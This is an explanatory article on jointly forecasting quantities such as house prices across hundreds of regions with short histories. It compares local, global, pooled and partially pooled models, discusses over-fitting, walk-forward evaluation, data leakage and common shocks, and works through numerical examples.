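# Joint forecasting across many regions with short histories: pooling information and limiting over-parameterisation in deep forecasters

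## Why many regions with short histories are hard to forecast

Regional forecasting predicts one quantity in many places at once, such as house prices in every metropolitan area of a country or unemployment in every district. Statistical offices publish most such figures monthly, quarterly or yearly, and boundaries and definitions change, so a forecaster often has hundreds of regions but only a few dozen comparable past values for each. Together the regions have thousands of values, but each has too few to fit more than a very simple model on its own. A model in which every region can influence every other needs far more dates than are available.

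### The vocabulary

A panel is a table of the same quantity measured in N regions at T dates. For example, house-price growth in 300 regions over 60 quarters is a panel with N = 300 and T = 60. A lag is a past value used as an input, and p is the number of lags. Last quarter's growth in Leeds is the first lag in a forecast of this quarter's growth there. The horizon is the time between the last known value and the date being forecast, so predicting spring prices from data that end in winter has a horizon of one quarter.

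Regions also move together. A latent factor is an unobserved series that affects many regions at once, the way a nationwide tightening of credit affects house prices. A region's loading is its sensitivity to that factor, which might be large in a city of heavily indebted buyers and small in a farming district. A region's idiosyncratic component is whatever the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a factory closing in one town.

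Models differ in which regions' data are used to estimate the parameters and which are used to make each forecast. The forecaster fits a local model to one region, so the equation for Leeds comes from the history of Leeds alone. A global model has one set of parameters, which the forecaster fits to all regions. Leeds and Bradford then share an equation, but the forecast for Leeds still uses only past values from Leeds. In a joint model, the forecast for Leeds can also use what happened in Bradford last quarter. Deep-learning papers call the regions "channels". *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts networks into channel-independent ones, which correspond to global models here, and channel-dependent ones, which correspond to joint models.

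Pooling means estimating parameters from several regions' data together. Partial pooling moves each region's estimate part of the way towards the common one. For example, suppose we estimate the share of a price movement that carries over to the next quarter. If the estimate is 90% from Leeds data alone and 50% from all regions together, the partially pooled estimate for Leeds might be 60%. The term "partial pooling" is not quite standard, and *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses it for fitting one shared model to each group of series.

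### 300 regions, 60 quarters, four lags

An autoregression forecasts a series from its own lags. With four lags, it models this quarter's growth as a constant plus a weighted sum of growth in the previous four quarters, plus an error. Least squares fits the constant and the weights by minimising the sum of squared errors. Each row of data comes from a five-quarter window, with the first four values as inputs and the fifth as the target. The first window ends at quarter 5 and the last at quarter 60, which gives 56 rows, or T − p for a series of length T and p lags. A local autoregression fits five parameters to those rows.

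A vector autoregression, or VAR, does this for all regions together and gives each region the lags of all the others. Write y(t) for the list of 300 growth rates in quarter t. Then

y(t) = c + A₁y(t−1) + A₂y(t−2) + A₃y(t−3) + A₄y(t−4) + e(t)

where c is a list of constants, e(t) a list of errors, and each A a table with 300 rows and 300 columns. The entry in row i and column j of A₁ is the change in the forecast for region i when last quarter's value in region j rises by one unit. Four such tables hold 300 × 300 × 4 = 360,000 lag coefficients. The whole panel holds 18,000 numbers.

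Adding regions makes this worse. *Large Vector Auto Regressions* (2011) notes that the number of coefficients is the number of series squared times the number of lags, while the number of observations grows only in proportion to the number of series. A 301st region would add 60 observations and 2,404 coefficients. Estimating the 300 equations together doesn't help, because, as *Penalized Estimation and Forecasting of Multiple Subject Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2020) points out, least squares on an unrestricted VAR is the same as a separate regression for each equation. Each equation therefore has 1,200 lag coefficients to estimate from 56 rows. Even matching the number of rows to the number of coefficients would take about 300 years of quarterly data. A model with more adjustable parameters than observations to fit them to is over-parameterised. One remedy is a low-rank restriction, which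 builds each large table of coefficients from a few shared patterns.

A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function built from units called nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A common activation turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Benidis, Rangapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Neural forecasting*, describe the feed-forward network as layers of such nodes, with values passing in one direction only. The inputs feed a hidden layer, which feeds an output layer that produces the forecast. Training starts from rough initial weights, measures the error on some examples, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that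 lowers it. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, repeats many times.

A joint network with one hidden layer of 64 nodes has 96,364 parameters to fit from 56 training examples. Each hidden node receives all 1,200 lags, so the hidden layer has 1,200 × 64 weights and 64 biases, 76,864 in all. Each of the 300 outputs receives 64 values and has its own bias, which adds 19,500. Each training example is one quarter, with 1,200 inputs and 300 targets.

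A global network of the same width has only four inputs and one output, so it has 385 parameters: 4 × 64 + 64 = 320 for the hidden layer and 64 + 1 = 65 for the output. Each region in each usable quarter is now an example, giving 300 × 56 = 16,800 examples. They are not independent, because regions that share a shock provide partly overlapping information.

| Model | Parameters | Examples to fit them to |
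|---|---|---|
| Local autoregression, one region | 5 | 56 |
| Local network, one region | 385 | 56 |
| VAR, one equation | 1,200, plus a constant | 56 |
| Joint network | 96,364 | 56 |
| Global network | 385 | 16,800, not independent |

The global network achieves its favourable ratio by leaving out data from neighbouring regions. If a boom in London reaches Reading two quarters later, only a joint model can use the London figure to forecast Reading. But a joint model does not need 1,200 inputs per region. In *Forecasting with panel data*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) forecast quarterly house-price growth in 362 US metropolitan areas from windows of 60 quarters, dimensions very close to those of the example. Their equation for each area has five coefficients: a constant and one each for the area's own first lag, the lagged average of areas within 100 miles, the lagged average of the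 wider region and the lagged national average. The national average is a rough, observable proxy for a latent factor.

Panels of this shape are rare in the deep-learning literature. The standard Traffic data set has 862 series with 17,544 hourly readings each, according to *MFRS* (2025). That is about 20 dates for every series, whereas the example has five regions for every date. A joint network with four lags would have 17,540 training examples on Traffic, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would perform on the example's 56. Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Panel Data Forecasting*, note that forecasters commonly use VARs for panels with few series and many dates. They add that on short panels, estimation error is likely to outweigh any gain from machine learning's flexible nonlinear functions.

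### What over-fitting looks like

In-sample error is the error on the data used to fit the parameters. Out-of-sample error is the error on dates not used to fit or choose the model. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, call the difference between them the generalisation gap. A large gap is the usual sign of over-fitting, in which the parameters reflect chance features of the sample as well as its regularities.

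A textbook case shows how the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error grows as predictors are added. Suppose growth in one region depends on four predictors, and the forecaster adds others that are irrelevant. Suppose also that the predictors are independent and normally distributed, which real lags are not, that there are n = 56 rows, and that the unavoidable error has variance 1. With K predictors, including the four relevant ones, least squares gives an average squared error of 1 − K/n in-sample and 1 + K/(n − K − 1) out-of-sample. These errors are 0.93 and 1.08 with only the four relevant predictors, 0.50 and 2.04 with 28 predictors, and 0.11 and 11 with 50.

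In-sample error reaches zero at 56 predictors, and the VAR equation has 1,200 coefficients. It can therefore fit the 56 targets exactly, whatever their values. The fit would still be perfect if the growth rates of Leeds were replaced with the results of 56 coin tosses. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, because the coefficients can be shifted in 1,144 independent directions without changing any fitted value. These shifts do change the forecast for quarter 61, and the data give no reason to prefer one forecast to another.

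*VARX-L* (2015), a paper on restricting large VARs, states that without restrictions these models forecast monthly, quarterly or annual data inaccurately and react sharply to small changes in the economy. Teaching slides from DHIS2, a health-data software project, make the general point that "A model which fits the training data well will not necessarily forecast well". Some very large models do fit their training data perfectly and still forecast well, so the fit does not show whether a model will forecast well or badly. Only a test on later dates can show that.

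### Testing by walking forward

The standard test imitates what a forecaster would have done at the time. The evaluator fits the model to quarters 1 to 40, forecasts quarter 41 for all 300 regions and records the errors, then adds the data for quarter 41 and forecasts quarter 42, and so on to the end. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call this rolling-origin evaluation, where the origin is the last known date. The training data can grow at each step (an expanding window) or keep a constant length by dropping the oldest quarter (a rolling window). Pesaran and colleagues roll a 60-quarter window from 1991 to 2023 and obtain 128 forecasts per area. Any choice among models, such as the number of lags or hidden nodes, must also use only data from before the quarter being tested.

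Short histories leave little data for training and testing. At quarter 40 the joint network has only 36 training examples rather than the full 56, and the evaluation covers only 20 test dates. Those dates yield 6,000 errors, but if there was a national slump in quarter 47, 300 of them would largely reflect that one event. Hewamalage and colleagues favour the expanding window for short series because it discards no data.

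Two summaries of those errors recur throughout the literature. The mean squared forecast error, MSFE, is the average of the squared differences between outcome and forecast, first over the test dates for one region and then, usually, over regions:

MSFE for region i = (1/n) × Σ (outcome − forecast)², with n the number of test dates.

Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight, so volatile regions can dominate the average. Many papers therefore report the ratio of a method's MSFE to that of a benchmark, where 0.9 means a 10% reduction. Even then, a method can do well on average while making forecasts much worse in a few regions. Pick and Timmermann point out that a forecaster who wants to avoid very large errors in any single region may rank methods differently from one who cares about the average.

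The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) does not depend on the units of the data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing a model's mean absolute error by the mean absolute error, in the training data, of a naive forecast that repeats the last known value. If the mean absolute change in a region's growth from one quarter to the next was 0.8 percentage points in the training period, and a model's mean absolute error in the test period is 0.6 points, its MASE is 0.75. A value below 1 does not prove that the model beat the naive forecast in the test period, because growth may have changed less from quarter to quarter then than in the training period.

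### Why random hold-outs leak

Machine-learning software often sets aside a random fifth of the rows for testing, which in the example would be a fifth of the 16,800 region-dates. For any quarter, including the worst of a slump, about 240 of the 300 regions would then remain in the training data. The lagged values for these regions share patterns specific to that quarter, so a flexible model can learn that such inputs precede a collapse and then "forecast" the collapse in the 60 or so held-out regions. This is data leakage, because nobody forecasting in real time would have had that information.

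Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, measured the effect of data leakage using 3,058 US counties over 20 years, 2000 to 2019. They fitted 480 models of county income and compared ways of splitting the data. Splitting at random by county-year puts both later years and the test counties in the training set. Holding out whole counties or whole states still leaves later years in the training set. Splitting by time puts every county in both the training and test sets, which is harmless when the aim is to forecast those same counties later. With XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, leakage made the mean squared error on income look more than 17% lower than it was.

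The distortion was worst where forecasts would have mattered most, in predicting which counties would see income fall in 2009. Cerqua and colleagues report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a county where income fell above one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Random forests, another method that combines decision trees, scored 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without it, which is worse than guessing. Some of the leaking models also used predictors from the same year as the outcome, so random splitting does not account for the entire gap.

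Hewamalage and colleagues defend random hold-outs in one case: a pure autoregression on a stationary series (one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time), provided the model's errors are uncorrelated. They recommend them for short series, where walk-forward evaluation wastes data. But their argument requires errors in different rows to be independent, and a shock shared across regions violates that condition even when each region's errors are uncorrelated over time. Holding out whole quarters for all regions would avoid that leak, but the model would still train on data from later quarters.

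Leakage can also enter through data from outside the panel. A pretrained forecaster, or time series foundation model, is a network trained on a large collection of other series and then applied to new ones with little or no further training. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Madrid ridership during 2024 in which the metro series were excluded from training. The mean absolute error on the metro was 439 when the bus, road and train series used for training ended at the start of the test period, and 248 when they continued through it.

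Nearly all of those series were closely related to the target. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran another test in which only seven of the 484 training series were stock indices. The series averaged about 420 observations each. Extending the seven indices through 2020 cut the error in forecasting the S&P 500, which was not in the training data, from about 217 to 190 during the crash and made almost no difference afterwards. They conclude that, for every series, a fair test must begin after the latest date in any competing model's training data. In a panel of 60 quarters, that can leave only a handful for testing a pretrained forecaster.

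## Theory: when one shared model beats a separate model for each region

In theory, using one global model for 300 regions can add less forecast error than its restrictions suggest, and with short histories it often adds less than estimating 300 local models does. The result depends on how much past data the model uses as input, how long the histories are and how much the regions differ. A global model looks more restrictive than local ones, and many forecasters have used it only for series they believed to be alike.

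### What a single function can reproduce

A local method is a fixed procedure that turns one region's history into a forecast. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove in their first proposition that a global model with access to each region's full history is no more restrictive, because for any local method, some single function gives the same forecasts for all the regions. The converse is also true, because a local procedure could ignore the data and return the global function every time.

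The proof builds the function as a lookup table. Suppose a local method has turned 300 histories of 60 quarters into 300 forecasts. The method computes each forecast from its history alone, so identical histories always get the same forecast. A table listing each history next to its forecast is therefore a function, because it never assigns two outputs to one input. A flexible enough formula can reproduce all 300 entries.

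This argument holds only if the input is the region's own past. Montero-Manso and Hyndman contrast this with predicting ice cream and umbrella sales from temperature alone. Sales of the two products respond differently to the same temperature, so no single function of temperature can fit both.

The proposition establishes only that a matching global function exists. Building the lookup table requires first making the 300 local forecasts, and the table has no entry for any other history. The proposition does not establish whether least squares or gradient descent would find a good global function from 16,800 examples.

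The equivalence also fails when the model uses only the most recent values. Suppose 90% of a deviation from average growth carries over to the next quarter in Leeds, but only 10% does in Bradford. If growth in both cities was 2 percentage points above average last quarter, local models with one lag forecast deviations of 1.8 points for Leeds and 0.2 for Bradford. A global model with one lag has the same input for both cities, so it must produce the same forecast. More lags would help distinguish the cities, because past deviations lasted much longer in Leeds than in Bradford.

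Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, turn this point into a theorem. They assume that all series follow the same type of process with different parameters, and that each value depends on the previous P values plus noise. A global model then needs a window of more than P values to reach the lowest possible error, unless the last P values already settle what the region-specific forecast should be. The best forecast is an average over all plausible parameter values, weighted by how probable the window makes each of them. Its expected squared error is

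noise variance + average variance of the region-specific forecast, given the window

where the region-specific forecast is the one a forecaster would make knowing that region's parameters. If the window leaves 90% and 10% carry-over equally likely, the best forecast in the example is the midpoint, 1.0. That is 0.8 away from either region-specific forecast and adds 0.64 to the expected squared error. If a longer window makes 90% carry-over nine times as likely as 10%, the best forecast becomes 1.64 and the extra error falls to 0.23.

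Butera and colleagues checked the mechanism on 1,000 simulated series in which each value depended on the previous two. Local networks came close to the minimum error with two lags, while a global network needed many more. The global network also came close with two recent values plus 46 older ones from the same series, with a gap of 50 steps between the two groups. The older values did not directly affect the next one, so they must have helped by identifying the process that generated the series.

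That experiment needs at least 98 values per series, more than a panel of 60 quarters provides. In a short panel, even moderately long windows noticeably reduce the data available for fitting. With 20 lags instead of four, each region supplies 40 rows rather than 56. The forecaster could instead include the region as an input to the model. But Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a global linear model with a separate indicator for each region, interacting with every lag, is equivalent to the set of local linear models.

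### Why more regions help a global model and not 300 local ones

The usual argument for a global model is that it should over-fit less. Montero-Manso and Hyndman support this argument by comparing upper limits on out-of-sample error. They measure error by a loss between 0 and 1, such as the absolute error in percentage points, capped at 10 and divided by 10. Suppose the panel supplies M independent examples.

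Their starting point is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities. It applies to a forecasting function that the forecaster fixed before looking at the data. The probability that this function's average in-sample loss differs from its expected loss by t or more is at most

2 × exp(−2Mt²)

With N = 300 regions and n = 56 independent dates in each, M = nN = 16,800. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = 0.01. The in-sample loss of such a function is therefore a very good estimate of its loss on new data.

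Fitting a model breaks the condition, because the forecaster picks a function precisely for its low in-sample loss. The union bound repairs the argument. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If the forecaster chooses among |H| functions, the probability that any of them has a gap of t or more is at most |H| × 2 exp(−2Mt²). Setting this equal to a tolerance δ and solving for t gives

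t = √[(log|H| + log(2/δ)) / (2nN)]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the out-of-sample loss is then below the in-sample loss plus t, whichever function the forecaster picks.

The second proposition follows from counting the functions each method can choose from. A local method that chooses among three candidates for each of 300 regions has 3³⁰⁰ possible combinations for the whole panel. Each new region increases both log|H| and the amount of data, and these effects roughly cancel, so t barely changes. A global method chooses one function for all regions, so its log|H| does not depend on the number of regions, and t falls as regions are added.

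To put a number on |H|, Montero-Manso and Hyndman count the values a computer can store. A 64-bit parameter has about 2⁶⁴ possible values, so a model with four lags and no constant has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, whose natural logarithm is 177. For the 300-region example with δ = 0.05:

| Model | Total parameters | log of the number of functions | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 local models, four lags each | 1,200 | 53,234 | 1.26 |
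| One global model, four lags | 4 | 177 | 0.07 |
| One global network | 385 | 17,079 | 0.71 |

The limit for the local models is vacuous because it is the in-sample loss plus 1.26, and the loss can't exceed 1. With 3,000 regions the local figure would still be 1.26, while the global figures would fall to 0.02 and 0.23. Only longer histories would lower the local figure, and bringing t below 1 would take 89 independent dates per region.

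The limits for the global models are loose too, and the ordering of the three models is more informative than the values. On the 10-point scale, 0.07 is 0.7 percentage points of growth and 0.71 is about 7 points. The limits also depend on an arbitrary choice of how many bits are used to store each parameter. Using 16 bits would halve all three, lowering the local model's to 0.63, but would barely change the forecasts. Autocorrelation raises the limits. If 56 correlated dates carry only as much information as 28 independent ones, every limit rises by about 41% and the network's reaches 1.01. The proof also assumes that regions are independent, which common shocks violate.

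A smaller upper limit on out-of-sample loss doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Suppose the in-sample loss is 0.08 for the local models and 0.10 for the global one, which gives upper limits of 1.34 and 0.17. The actual out-of-sample losses could still be 0.12 and 0.15, so the local models would forecast better despite their much larger limit. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore describe choosing the method with the smaller limit as a heuristic. The comparison also concerns the average over all regions. For Leeds alone, with the same set of candidate functions, the local model has the smaller limit, because a function fitted only to Leeds can't have a higher in-sample loss there than one fitted to all regions.

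The local and global complexity terms are equal when the global model has as many parameters as all the local models combined, which is 1,200 in the example. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that a global model can therefore be much more complex than any single local model, through longer memory, nonlinear terms or separate models for groups of series. In a panel of 60 quarters, longer memory can add only a small fraction of those 1,200 parameters. The bound for the global model also becomes vacuous above about 757 parameters, so between there and 1,200 the argument relies on comparing two vacuous bounds.

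*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) likewise says the choice depends on the task, the available data and model complexity. It adds that a global model can forecast series not in its training data. This matters when a boundary change creates a new district with too little history for its own model.

### Estimation error against differences between regions

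Pesaran and colleagues compare the forecast errors themselves rather than upper limits on them. The price is a stronger assumption: the model is linear, and each region's coefficients equal a common average plus a regional deviation. With n rows per region and many regions, the average MSFE is approximately

- σ² + h/n with separate estimation for each region
- σ² + Δ with one set of coefficients for all regions

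Here σ² is the average variance of the noise, which no method can remove. h/n is the error added by estimating coefficients from a short history, and Δ is the error added by ignoring the differences between regions. Pooling has the lower MSFE when Δ is smaller than h/n. Longer histories reduce h/n but not Δ. Adding regions doesn't reduce Δ either, because it gives a more precise estimate of the average coefficients, which are still wrong for a region that differs from the average.

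A model with a single coefficient shows where the two methods cross over. Let the outcome in region i be bᵢx + e, where e is noise with variance σ², x is a predictor unaffected by past outcomes, and s² is the average of x² over the n rows. The slopes bᵢ vary across regions around an average b with variance ω². Least squares on one region's data gives

estimate of bᵢ = Σxy / Σx² = bᵢ + Σxe / Σx²

The last term is the estimation error, and its variance is V = σ²/(ns²). If the predictor's value in the forecast period is x*, the local forecast has an MSFE of σ² + x*²V. The pooled estimate is almost exactly b when N is large, so it misses the regional slope by bᵢ − b and has an average MSFE of σ² + x*²ω². Since x*² multiplies both extra terms, it cancels from the comparison, and pooling wins when

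ω² < σ²/(ns²), or equivalently n < σ²/(ω²s²)

If σ² = s² = 1, then with 56 rows pooling beats separate models when the standard deviation of the slopes across regions is below 0.134. If that standard deviation is 0.1, pooling is better up to 100 rows, and if it is 0.2, only up to 25 rows.

With one coefficient, pooling makes little difference. When the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and x* = 1, the MSFE is 1.018 for the local model and 1.010 for the pooled one. The gap grows quickly with the number of coefficients. With 20 independent predictors, the textbook formula used earlier for over-fitting gives the local model an MSFE of about 1.57. The pooled model's MSFE is about 1.20, which is 24% lower, even though all 20 coefficients differ between regions.

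When the model includes lagged growth, regions where growth is more persistent carry more weight in a pooled regression because their growth has larger swings. If the carry-over from one period's growth to the next is 20% in half the regions and 80% in the other half, with equal noise, the pooled estimate is 64% rather than 50%. Pesaran and colleagues consider carry-over spread evenly between −20% and 80%. With a noise variance of 1, pooling then adds 0.117 to the MSFE, while estimating one coefficient separately from 56 rows adds only about 0.018, so separate estimation is clearly better. If the range runs from −1% to 99%, pooling adds 0.211.

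Fixed-effects estimation gives each region its own constant but uses common slopes. It suits regions with different average growth rates but similar dynamics. The table below compares it with the other two methods for a model with a constant and one predictor. The comparison assumes the predictor is unaffected by past outcomes and averages zero in every region, and that the constants vary across regions with variance τ², independently of the slopes. In the table, d is the predictor's distance from its mean in the forecast period.

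| Method | Estimated separately for each region | Expected squared error above σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | constant and slope | σ²/n + Vd² |
| Fixed effects | constant | σ²/n + ω²d² |
| Pooled | nothing | τ² + ω²d² |

Suppose the constants have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the slopes 0.1, with 56 rows and d = 1. The extra errors are 0.036 for individual estimation, 0.028 for fixed effects and 0.100 for pooling. Fixed effects has the smallest error because the constants differ enough between regions to justify estimating them separately, while estimating separate slopes adds more error than it removes. When the predictor is at its mean, individual estimation and fixed effects have the same error, since an error in the slope has no effect there. Individual estimation therefore does relatively badly in quarters when the predictor is far from its mean. If the predictor is a lag, the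 formula for fixed effects has an extra term that shrinks as histories lengthen.

### Partial pooling

The forecaster need not choose between the local and the pooled estimate. Give the local estimate a weight w and the common one 1 − w. In the one-coefficient model, the error in the resulting slope combines w times the estimation error with 1 − w times the regional deviation. The two are independent, so the expected squared error of the slope is w²V + (1 − w)²ω². It is lowest at

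w = ω² / (ω² + V), where V = σ²/(ns²)

and its lowest value is ω²V/(ω² + V), which is below both ω² and V. With 56 rows and a standard deviation of 0.1 across slopes, w is 0.36 and the extra error at x* = 1 is 0.006, against 0.010 for full pooling and 0.018 for separate estimation. In the earlier example, where the estimate for Leeds moved from 90% to 60% because the common figure was 50%, w was a quarter. That is the right weight if the variance of the local estimate's error is three times the variance of the true slopes.

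Empirical Bayes estimation applies this formula to all the coefficients at once. The spread of coefficients across regions describes what the forecaster believes about Leeds before seeing its data. The method is called "empirical" because the forecaster estimates that spread from the panel. The weight w is smaller in noisier regions. If a region's noise variance is four times as high, w falls from 0.36 to 0.12 and the estimate moves much closer to the average. As histories lengthen, w approaches 1 everywhere and the forecasts approach those of the local models.

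The formula includes ω², which is unobserved. Estimating it by the variance of the local estimates across regions gives about ω² + V, because that variance includes estimation error. Pick and Timmermann describe a correction that subtracts the average estimation variance, with limits to keep the weights between 0 and 1. Without the correction, w in the example would be 0.61 instead of 0.36. Even if every region had the same slope, the uncorrected formula would give the local estimate a weight of about one half. The empirical Bayes estimator in Pesaran and colleagues uses the uncorrected variance, so on short panels it pools less than is optimal in theory.

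Forecast combination averages the two forecasts instead of the two sets of coefficients. Pesaran and colleagues derive a single weight for all regions, and when the predictors are unaffected by past outcomes it has the same structure as before:

weight on the local forecast = Δ / (Δ + h/n)

Lags add a term for the covariance between estimation errors and regional deviations. The forecaster can estimate a common weight from the whole panel, whereas region-specific weights estimated from short histories are noisy. Region-specific weights coincide with the empirical Bayes weights when there is one coefficient, and otherwise depend on the current values of the predictors. Pick and Timmermann write that the MSFE of the best combination equals w times the MSFE of the local forecast, but this is true only of the part above the noise variance σ², which no weighting can remove.

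Partial pooling is best on average, but an unusual region can do better with its own local model. With w = 0.36, this happens when the region's slope is more than about 1.9 standard deviations from the average, which is true of roughly one region in 20 if the slopes follow a normal distribution. Pesaran and colleagues nevertheless found partial pooling more reliable than either full pooling or separate models, both in simulations and on real data.

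The weight formula also clarifies what a global network could do with a long window. When slopes and noise are normally distributed, the weighted average in Butera and colleagues' analysis reduces to partial pooling. For a process with one lag, the best forecast is

[w × (slope estimated from the window) + (1 − w) × (average slope)] × last value

A network that approximated this expression would adjust to each region without needing a region label. A global linear model cannot do this, because the slope estimated from the window is a nonlinear function of the inputs, a ratio of sums of their products. This is a reason to prefer a nonlinear global model even when every region follows a linear process. However, the network still has to learn the expression from the panel, and a four-lag window contains little information about the slope.

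### Groups of regions

A forecaster can also divide the regions into groups and fit one model to each group. Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat local and global models as the two extremes of this approach, with either a separate group for each region or one group for all of them. If the 300 regions are split into ten groups of 30, each with its own four-lag model, the models have 40 parameters in total and t is 0.23, compared with 0.07 for one group and 1.26 for 300 groups.

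That figure requires the forecaster to fix the groups before looking at the data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman leave data-driven clustering out of their analysis because, they argue, the number of possible groupings would make the limit too loose to be useful. In this example, however, using the data to assign regions to ten groups has only a modest effect. There are at most 10³⁰⁰ ways to assign 300 regions to ten groups, which adds 691 to log|H| and raises t from 0.23 to 0.27. Recording a region's group takes about 3.3 bits, compared with 256 bits for four coefficients of its own.

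Grouping reduces forecast error if it puts regions with similar coefficients together. Suppose the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, so that pooling all regions adds 0.040 to the MSFE, while estimating each region separately adds 0.018. If differences between the ten groups account for three quarters of the variance in slopes, pooling within groups adds only about 0.011. With random groups, it would still add close to 0.040.

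Short histories make it hard to assign regions to the right groups. Suppose there are two equally large groups, with slopes of 0.3 and 0.7, and a forecaster assigns each region by whether its own estimated slope is above or below 0.5. With 56 rows per region, about 7% of regions are misassigned. If the slopes are 0.4 and 0.6, 23% are. Groups known in advance, such as states or industries, avoid this problem. Pesaran and colleagues note that their results carry over to such groups, provided each group is large enough and its members are only weakly dependent on one another.

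However, official groupings may not match the differences that matter for forecasting. Montero-Manso and Hyndman define the relatedness of a group of series only relative to a particular model and loss. A port and a university town with little else in common could share a four-lag equation for house prices, while two neighbouring districts could need different equations. Partial pooling within groups offers some protection, because a region placed in the wrong group keeps part of its own estimate. In the example with ten groups, it lowers the extra error from 0.011 to about 0.007, compared with 0.012 for partial pooling towards the national average.

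## Theory: what extra regions cannot teach about shocks they all share

A panel of 300 regions and 60 quarters has 18,000 observations but covers only 60 quarters of national history. If a credit squeeze hits every region in quarter 47, the panel contains 300 measurements of one squeeze. A forecaster can use them to estimate precisely how severe it was, but can learn how long such squeezes usually last only from other squeezes.

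### Where the pooling results assume independence

Montero-Manso and Hyndman assume independent regions when they bound out-of-sample loss, but not when they prove that one function can match any set of local forecasts. Without independence, they note, the set of series could be one on which global methods fail. For dependent series they suggest a joint model such as a VAR, but a short panel has too little data to estimate one without heavy restrictions.

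For pooled and empirical Bayes forecasts to be optimal, Pesaran and colleagues require regional shocks to be independent of one another, or at least so weakly dependent that they cancel out in a large average. The error of each local forecast does not depend on this condition. They write that if the condition fails, the model is missing strong common factors, and they leave that case outside their theory.

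### What 300 correlated regions are worth

Suppose that at any date the values in every pair of regions have correlation r and that each value has variance σ². The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

An average of M independent regions would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of regions:

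M = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

With N = 300, M is 18.8 when r = 0.05 and 3.3 when r = 0.3. M cannot exceed 1/r, however many regions the forecaster adds.

This formula applies to estimating a common mean. For a slope, the relevant correlation is between different regions' products of predictor and error. If the predictors have correlation r₁ across regions, the errors have correlation r₂, and the predictors are independent of the errors, these products have correlation r₁r₂. In an autoregression with the same coefficients in every region, the lags and the errors are about equally correlated across regions, so r² replaces r.

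| Correlation r | Regions | Effective number for a common mean | Effective number for a common lag coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 18.8 | 172 |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 19.9 | 353 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 11.1 |

If the errors are normally distributed, the last column also applies to the average squared error in a test. With r = 0.3, the 6,000 errors from 20 test quarters estimate that average as precisely as about 215 independent errors would.

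These figures are only a rough guide for training a network. Each weight responds to a different combination of inputs and errors, so no single effective number applies to all of them. Real correlations also vary and are usually higher between neighbouring regions.

Shared shocks affect local estimates as well as pooled ones, so they do not necessarily favour local models. In the one-coefficient model of the previous section, let V be the variance of a local slope estimate and q the correlation between the estimation errors of two regions. With many regions, the pooled estimate has an error variance of about qV, whereas it would be near zero if the errors were independent. Pooling is therefore more accurate when the variance of the true slopes is below (1 − q)V, compared with V under independence. With 56 rows and q = 0.09, this lowers the limit on the standard deviation of the true slopes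 only from 0.134 to 0.127.

Data from a single date can mislead much more. Andrews (2005), in *Cross-Section Regression with Common Shocks*, studied least squares on one cross-section and found common shocks harmless in some circumstances and "quite problematic in others". Suppose a forecaster uses household debt to predict growth across cities, and indebted cities have larger loadings on a credit factor. In a quarter when credit tightens, the estimated effect of debt includes the effect of the tightening. Adding cities makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the long-run effect. Andrews shows that when the conditions for consistency fail, test statistics grow without limit as the sample grows, even if the null hypothesis is true.

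### Three things to learn about a shared shock

A model with one latent factor separates what more regions can teach from what only more dates can:

growth in region i = λᵢf(t) + uᵢ(t)

f(t) = φf(t − 1) + new shock

Here λᵢ is region i's loading on the factor f(t), and uᵢ(t) is its idiosyncratic component, which is independent across regions. The coefficient φ measures how much of the factor carries over to the next quarter. A forecaster has to estimate the factor's current value, each region's loading and φ.

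Suppose the factor and the idiosyncratic components each have variance 1, the average squared loading is 1 and φ is 0.75. The table gives approximate standard errors for each quantity when the forecaster knows the other inputs to that calculation.

| Quantity | 300 regions, 60 dates | 3,000 regions, 60 dates | 300 regions, 240 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor's value at one date | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
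| One region's loading | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.065 |
| Carry-over φ | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.043 |

Adding regions improves the estimate of the factor at a given date, because each region provides a noisy reading of it. The loading for Leeds affects only the Leeds data, so learning it takes a longer history. The estimate of φ comes from 59 pairs of consecutive factor values, and adding regions does not increase the number of pairs.

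An error in φ affects the forecasts for all regions at once. If the factor stands at −3 in a slump and φ is estimated at 0.66, the forecast of the factor for next quarter is −1.98, when the best forecast is −2.25. Forecasts for regions with a loading of 1 are each 0.27 points too high, and averaging over regions does not remove the error. By contrast, if the idiosyncratic components shared a carry-over of 0.75, it could be estimated from the whole panel's 17,700 pairs, with a standard error of about 0.005. Pooling therefore helps a global model estimate how local shocks fade much more than how national ones do.

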